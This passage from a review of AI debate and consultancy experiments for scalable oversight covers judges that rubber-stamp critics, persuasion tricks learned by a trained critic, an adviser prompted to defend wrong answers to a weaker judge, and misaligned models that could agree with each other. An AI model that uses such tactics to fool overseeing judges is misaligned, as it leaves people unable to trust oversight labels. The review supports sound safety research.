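### What changed the size of the gain

Rebuttals made almost no difference. For the three pairings that gained from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. The 2024 comparison also found no benefit from extra rounds. With the larger Qwen models, a full debate on a programming problem cost about 6 cents, compared with about 2 cents for one that stopped at the critic's opening, so a single critique is better value when a developer needs only a verdict.

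The researchers also tested whether debate did better only because of the extra work from a second model. They ran a version of consultancy in which two consultants each wrote and defended a solution. On the programming problems, this changed the larger Qwen judge's score by 2.1 points, which is not significant, and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points. A second consultant had helped much more on the science-fiction stories, where the two argued for opposite answers. On the programming problems, each consultant praised its own solution without looking for mistakes in the other's.

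The judge's instructions mattered more. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and trace an example independently, which sometimes led it to invent bugs. In one case it rejected a correct program because a line would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented that. The researchers removed the warnings and also tried using the debaters' model, Qwen3.5-122B, as the judge.

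| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

With the simpler prompt, scores for debate hardly moved, while those for consultancy rose. About half of debate's original lead came from the first prompt, which handicapped a judge who heard only one side. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores under every protocol, partly because the model more often gave its verdict in an unusable format, and debate still had no lead with that judge.

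A stronger judge gains less because it can find the mistakes without help. Together with the failure of the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, this suggests that debate helps most when the judge is clearly weaker than the critic but can still follow an objection. The 2024 results for GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B pointed the same way, though much less clearly. Five pairings are a narrow basis for a general rule, and each of the two logic results rests on only 120 puzzles. The two null results could also have missed real gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

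### June: mathematics

The June update added 738 to 745 olympiad-style problems for two Qwen pairings and 721 for the gpt-oss pairing. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight pairings, because it helped the larger Qwen models and gpt-oss on mathematics. It made no significant difference for gpt-oss on code or for the smaller Qwen models on either subject.

The macro-F1 scores on mathematics make the gains look less impressive.

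| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Consultancy was the worst protocol for all three judges. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that hearing a proposer defend its solution makes weaker judges agree with it too often. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as it did after a debate, so debate beat consultancy for that judge only by avoiding this harm. The smaller Qwen judge did best when no speeches followed the critic's opening. Only the larger Qwen judge improved on reading the solution alone, gaining about 5 points from a full debate, compared with 17 on code.

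Debate beat a judge that read only the solution by 15 points or more in three of the eight pairings and by about 5 in one. In the other four, it gained a point or less and sometimes did worse. This is better than the 2024 study's result on closed tasks, but the comparison depends on which baseline the reader thinks is fair.

Mathematics may also be a poor test. Elasky and colleagues left it out of the May version of their post because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. The benchmark grades only the final answer, so a critic that correctly points out a broken step may lead the judge to reject a solution that counts as right. The opposite also happened in a pilot, when a proposer concluded that a puzzle about 25 students needed 300 candies and the critic called the derivation sound, but the official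 answer was different. The group suggested grading each step against a rubric instead, but the June results still rely on final answers.

### Objections to the metric and to the critic

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments thought that macro-F1 might favor debate unfairly, because it gives higher scores to judges who use both verdicts about equally often. If half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random, a judge who says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, while one who says it 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so some of debate's lead could come from this effect.

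The researchers conceded that the metric has this weakness and reported three checks. They first calculated what a random guesser would score if it accepted solutions as often as the real judge did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debates and 86.4% after consultancies. Guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, whereas the observed difference was 14 points.

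They then used balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. Debate's lead was between 5.8 and 14.3 points in the five pairings where it had helped, and between −0.7 and 2.3 points in the others. The third check, Youden's J, is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones. It equals h − d in the formula for assigned consultancy, and is 0 for any judge that guesses or always agrees. Debate's lead on J was significant in the same five pairings. Plain accuracy also rose, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. These results answer the objection to the metric, although the figures in the reply compare debate only with consultancy, the weaker baseline on mathematics.

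The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, which makes the protocol a "scaffolded grader", an ordinary grader with another model's notes attached. The commenter argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case, in which one side tries to get a false answer accepted. The researchers agreed that their debates weren't adversarial and plan to train models under both designs. In their version, disagreement would reward one side and penalize the other, agreement would usually earn nothing, and both would lose if they agreed on a wrong solution.

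The disagreement is partly about what an experiment without training can show. These experiments did not train the critics with a reward, so the results measure how much a mostly cooperative critic helps a judge catch sincere mistakes, and give little evidence about a proposer that is trying to deceive. Two misaligned copies of a model could agree with each other. Kenton and colleagues point out that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying as hard as they can to win.

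On the other hand, a critic that must always object would agree with fewer wrong solutions but attack every correct one, and a weak judge may believe the objections. The critics' most common error was agreeing with a wrong solution, which they did on 7% to 20% of all questions. Objections to correct solutions were rarer, at about 1% to 2% on puzzles and 3% to 11% on code, where a critic can write a plausible but false account of what a program does.

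Another commenter noted that every judge came from the same model family as its critic. The judge might understand a related model's arguments more easily, or might share its blind spots. The researchers expected the blind spots to matter more and said they would test judges from other families.

### Checking the critic or following it

The June update also measured how often the judge was right when the critic was wrong. The table gives the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly.

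| Critic and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

All three judges did much worse when the critic made a mistake. Elasky and colleagues had told judges to verify solutions for themselves and to treat both sides critically, but they concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" it.

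The larger Qwen judge did its own verification in 98% of its correct verdicts after debates, yet it depended on the critic more than either of the judges that gained nothing on code. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that successful judges check the critic's arguments. The mismatch may arise because the checking rates cover only correct verdicts. It could also arise because a judge can write out many checks without testing anything that matters, as this one did with the sample inputs in the tree problem.

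Still, "rubber stamping" is too strong a description. A judge that simply copied the critic would repeat all of its errors, but the larger Qwen judge rejected the critic's view on about half of the questions the critic got wrong. Those questions are also harder than average, so even an independent judge would do worse on them.

The dependence is a problem for oversight whichever explanation is correct, because the judge is supposed to be the model that people trust. If its verdicts are about as good as the critic's, as they were in the three successful pairings, a developer could use the critic's opinion directly and get nearly the same labels. Debate adds safety only if the judge can resist a critic that is wrong on purpose, and none of these critics was designed to be.

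### July: choosing from thousands of arguments

Palaestra's experiments scored verdicts on existing solutions. Developers mainly want to use debate in training, where it matters whether a model that learns to win also learns to be right. In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a separate research group, published a cheaper test that imitates training by selecting from a large pool of samples.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B in the main tests, then judged the exchanges. It answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was right, and the researchers used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the proposer's chance of winning.

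From these scores they could calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of n solutions. If the pool holds N solutions and r is a solution's rank, with N for the highest score, the chance of choosing it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, and the top five have a combined 65% chance. Raising n simulates stronger training. The researchers did the same for the critic, selecting for low judge scores. They first calculated how each solution would fare against a selective critic, then had the proposer choose the one that held up best. This study measured how often the chosen solution was correct, whereas the earlier best-of-N studies measured the judge's accuracy.

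The experiments used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 rarely or only sometimes solved, taken from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step) and the first version of ARC-AGI (puzzles). With no critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. But on the programming tasks, and to some extent on the proofs, the proposer won the judge's approval more often while its solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic reduced this problem.

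A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. In the May study, rebuttals had no effect. The critics' instructions may explain the difference. Arcadia's critics had to attack every solution and could never concede, so a proposer with a correct solution always had a false objection to answer. The researchers also gave proposers more room to think, to match the extra text in a debate. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

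Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that using many critiques helped, mainly because averaging the judge's scores over them removed noise, and that selection added little except on code with a rebuttal. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the gains should come from the pressure on both sides.

A better critic can matter when it finds an input on which a program fails. One proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample input. A weak critique tried other inputs, miscalculated, and reported that the formula happened to match them, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique found an input for which the formula gave 6 instead of the correct 5. The critique mistakenly gave the right answer as 4, but the judge's confidence still fell to 0. On another programming problem,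 no critique found a working counterexample, and selecting among the critiques lowered accuracy.

Arcadia Alignment warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few questions. The debaters also had no private space to reason, so a critic often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it. The method can't discover a trick that works on every question, because it only chooses among arguments that a prompted model already writes. Training can discover such tricks, as when Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on mathematics and it learned to use bold type and capital letters and to declare that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

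## 2026: expert-level questions and weaker judges

The critics in the code and mathematics studies could agree with a solution, but they couldn't change sides once an exchange had begun. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let both models change their minds. The questions needed graduate-level knowledge, and the judges could answer few of them alone. The judges did better after these discussions than after debates, mainly because they approved whatever the two models had agreed on.

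### How two advisers settle a dispute

The protocol, disagreement resolution, borrows from mediation, in which a third party helps two people reach an agreement instead of ruling for one of them. It has five steps:

1. Two strong models answer the question separately and write out their reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and notes whose argument is stronger on each. The aim is to find the *crux*, the disputed premise or step that decides the answer.
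3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. If not, steps 2 and 3 repeat, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads the final positions and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer that both advisers share.

One example question asks for the intermediate value reached when making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7, which Claude Sonnet 4 gave. GPT-4o answered 6, relying on 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens. On the first turn, each model found the other's case more convincing and switched to its answer, and on the second, both switched back. On the third, Claude pointed out the unused 7 and kept its answer, and GPT-4o adopted it. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had chosen 6 when it answered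 alone but approved 3/7 after the debate.

GPT-4o was unusually easy to persuade. It adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, compared with 35% for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was the hardest of the four advisers to persuade.

The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA (a larger collection covering 285 graduate disciplines), and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in more than 100 subjects. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, two open models. As in the 2025 image study, the researchers kept only the questions on which the advisers disagreed, which left 620 cases. One of the two advisers was right in every case. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

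In the debate version, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In double consultancy, each adviser built its case over five turns without seeing the other's. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both judges and all three datasets.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
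| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser's first answer, no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

### Why debate did no better than guessing

Most of the judges' apparent 30-point gain in accuracy from debate came from having fewer answers to choose from. A judge working alone chose among all the options, of which a GPQA question has four. After a debate, it chose between two answers, one of them correct, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

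The result looks worse when neither adviser is stronger. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test after dropping questions until each adviser was right about half the time. Debate then averaged 42% and disagreement resolution 59% across the twelve combinations of judge, adviser pair and dataset. Judges sided with the wrong debater more often than the right one in nine of the twelve.

The choice of questions may be partly responsible. A question that a strong model gets wrong probably has a convincing wrong answer, which may mislead a weaker judge more than the randomly picked wrong answers in the nine-task study did.

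Independent advice beat debate by 8 points on average. It won eight of the twelve combinations, by up to 23 points on Humanity's Last Exam, while debate won four, each by 3 points or less. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive protocols generally outperformed independent consultants, but this is true of disagreement resolution, which won nine of the twelve comparisons, and not of debate. They suggest that a weak judge may struggle to follow a long exchange on very complex questions. The judge's instructions also differed between debate and independent advice, so rebuttals may not explain the whole gap.

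Rebuttals had helped a little on the science-fiction stories, but they seem to have made the judge's task harder here, where it could see everything the advisers saw.

### How little the judge decided

When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o mini approved their answer in 605 of 607 cases. They failed to agree in only 12. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy roughly as

accuracy ≈ P(both advisers end on the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree),

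where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of an unresolved dispute. For GPT-4o and Claude the last probability was about 0.5%, and for the other pair about 4%, so even a perfect judge could hardly have changed the score. The two judges' results on the same questions never differed by more than 4 points, whereas in debates they differed by as much as 22.

The 62.1% therefore mostly measures the advisers' own ability. Always taking the stronger adviser's first answer, with no discussion or judge, would have scored 64.6%. Disagreement resolution beat that rule in five of the twelve combinations, four of them on GPQA. However, the rule requires knowing which adviser is stronger, and it would score only about 50% on the balanced questions. Disagreement resolution scored 59% on those questions, which is the best evidence that the discussions themselves helped to find the truth.

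Discussion could also lead an adviser to abandon the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, one member of the GPT-4o and Claude pair began each discussion with the right answer, but the final verdicts were right about 38% of the time. The judge almost never overruled an agreement, so the adviser with the right answer must have given it up about 60% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Independent consultants scored 57% to 58% on the same questions.

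The researchers attribute the protocol's success to advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy. They converted the confidence ratings to probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and calculated β, the average squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster. β was about 0.1 when an adviser kept or adopted a right answer and about 0.5 when it kept or adopted a wrong one. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 and 0.56, so the advisers were probably almost as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers. The researchers' proof that disagreement resolution beats debate for weak judges also depends on confidence matching accuracy. It guarantees that both advisers end on the truth in at least 1 − 8β of cases, which is only 20% even when β is 0.1.

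### Honest advisers and stronger judges

Disagreement resolution depends on the advisers being honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and argue that a dishonest model would damage debate just as much. That argument is doubtful, because a debater has a reason to attack an opponent's false answer to the end, whereas a dishonest adviser in disagreement resolution only needs to persuade the other adviser. The judge will almost certainly approve the answer they agree on.

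The researchers did apply some milder pressures, telling an adviser to flatter or resist its partner and selecting the most persuasive of up to four messages. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71%. None of these tests had an adviser defend an answer it knew to be wrong.

Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate reversed with stronger judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each dataset by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. The choice of judge hardly affects accuracy under disagreement resolution, whereas debate becomes more accurate with a better judge. Gaps of about 3 points could easily be chance, though, and the test covers only one pair of advisers.

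### A single adviser and a judge that can refuse

A weak judge can also protect itself by withholding approval. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) builds a version of open consultancy around this idea. The stronger model gives an answer supported by three to five claims that the judge can check separately. In each of up to twelve turns, the judge accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds least convincing. An answer counts as trustworthy only if the judge accepts it and the stronger model never changed it.

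Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, used these runs to calculate how often the judge accepted right and wrong answers.

| Adviser and judge | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | GPQA | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% |
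| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% |

Haiku could tell Sonnet's right answers from its wrong ones on GPQA but not on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger judge, could still tell right answers from wrong ones on the same exam.

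Zhang and colleagues also tested dishonesty by giving Sonnet the correct answers to GPQA's 198 questions and telling it to defend a wrong one each time. Haiku accepted 12 of these defenses (6%), and 18 (9%) when Sonnet also knew that its judge was a smaller model. Both rates are below the 15% for Sonnet's sincere mistakes. Sincere mistakes may be more persuasive than prompted lies, but they also occur on harder questions, where Haiku is less able to object. The researchers didn't repeat the test on Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku would probably have been easier to fool.

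### Judges that start with a belief

Carro and colleagues studied another influence on the verdict, the judge's beliefs before anyone argues. In their October 2026 study of little-known scientific developments, each topic has a true and a false general belief and ten narrower questions. For supersonic aircraft, the true general belief is that people have built them and the false one is that nobody has. One narrower question is about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

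When the judges' instructions included no such belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, each by about 6 points. A single consultant lowered Claude's slightly more, from 84.4% to 76.6%. All three small open models were less accurate after debates. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%. Gemma 3 4B had a larger drop, the only one of the three that was statistically significant.

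To give debate more mistakes to correct, the researchers instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows the percentage of narrower questions the judge answered correctly before and after the debate.

| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
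| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 95.0 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Only the average gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were significant. GPT-5.2, the only judge that debate had clearly helped before, moved further toward whichever belief its instructions gave it. It was told to play a person with that belief, and reading the debate may have helped it stay in character. It probably had not come to believe anything false. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that telling a judge both to speak from a perspective and to revise it may have been contradictory.

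### Small judges that follow the order of speeches

The results for each order of presentation suggest that Gemma's accuracy fell to about 50% because it favored whichever argument came first, not because better arguments for the wrong side had persuaded it, as it had appeared. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% of the time when that argument came second. It therefore chose the first argument about 70% of the time, and slightly more often when that argument was wrong.

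Llama had the same bias, with 83.3% and 42.4%, but could still tell the two sides apart somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. Most of these studies present each debate in both orders, which keeps the bias from favoring one side, but the average still falls toward 50%. A low score for a small judge may therefore have little to do with the quality of the arguments.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

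Researchers who use model judges hope that a protocol that helps a weak model will also help a person. In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues warned that a model may not reproduce human judgment when the judge's own beliefs matter.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. The researchers asked 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o with scientific sources to cite argued for and against each claim. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Model judges with no special instructions scored 69.8% after debates, close to the human score, and models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored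 78.5%.

In the 2026 study, people and models had similar average accuracy, but the models' accuracy depended much more on whether their starting belief was true. The study included five experiments with 507 people. Those who judged alone after reading a debate on the question were right 57.6% of the time, and models with beliefs in their instructions were right 51% to 61% of the time. After the debate, people with the true belief were right 70% of the time and people with the false belief 44%, while the models scored 93% to 100% and 6% to 27%. People with the false belief had started at 20%, so they improved more than any of the models did, though the groups were too small for the gain to be significant on its own.

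The human result is fairly uncertain. People who read debates started 10 points less accurate than those who talked to a consultant and finished 9 points more accurate, but with 92 and 80 people in the two groups, the final difference is within the margin of error. The consultant's clearest effect was on people's confidence, which rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy fell slightly.

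Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. Among people in the 2026 study who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone. Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the stories, where setting aside verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised human accuracy to 94%. In the 2026 study, the models' confidence mostly reflected the belief in their instructions, and judges given the false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. If we tested a rule such as "send doubtful cases to an expert" on these models, we would learn little about how it works with people.

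Nobody has tested disagreement resolution on human judges. People consulting a single model in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did worse than they would have by always accepting its answer, so they might also overrule two advisers who agree, sometimes catching a false agreement and sometimes rejecting a true one. We can't tell which would happen more often from a model judge that approves 605 of 607 agreements.

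Human and model judges also differ when they vote in groups. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028). With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the same method gave 52.5% before and 55.3% after, not a significant change. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies corrects few of them. When seven judges discussed the debate before deciding, panels of identical models lost about 3 points, while panels that mixed five models gained 6. The mixed panels also had varied personas in their prompts, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.
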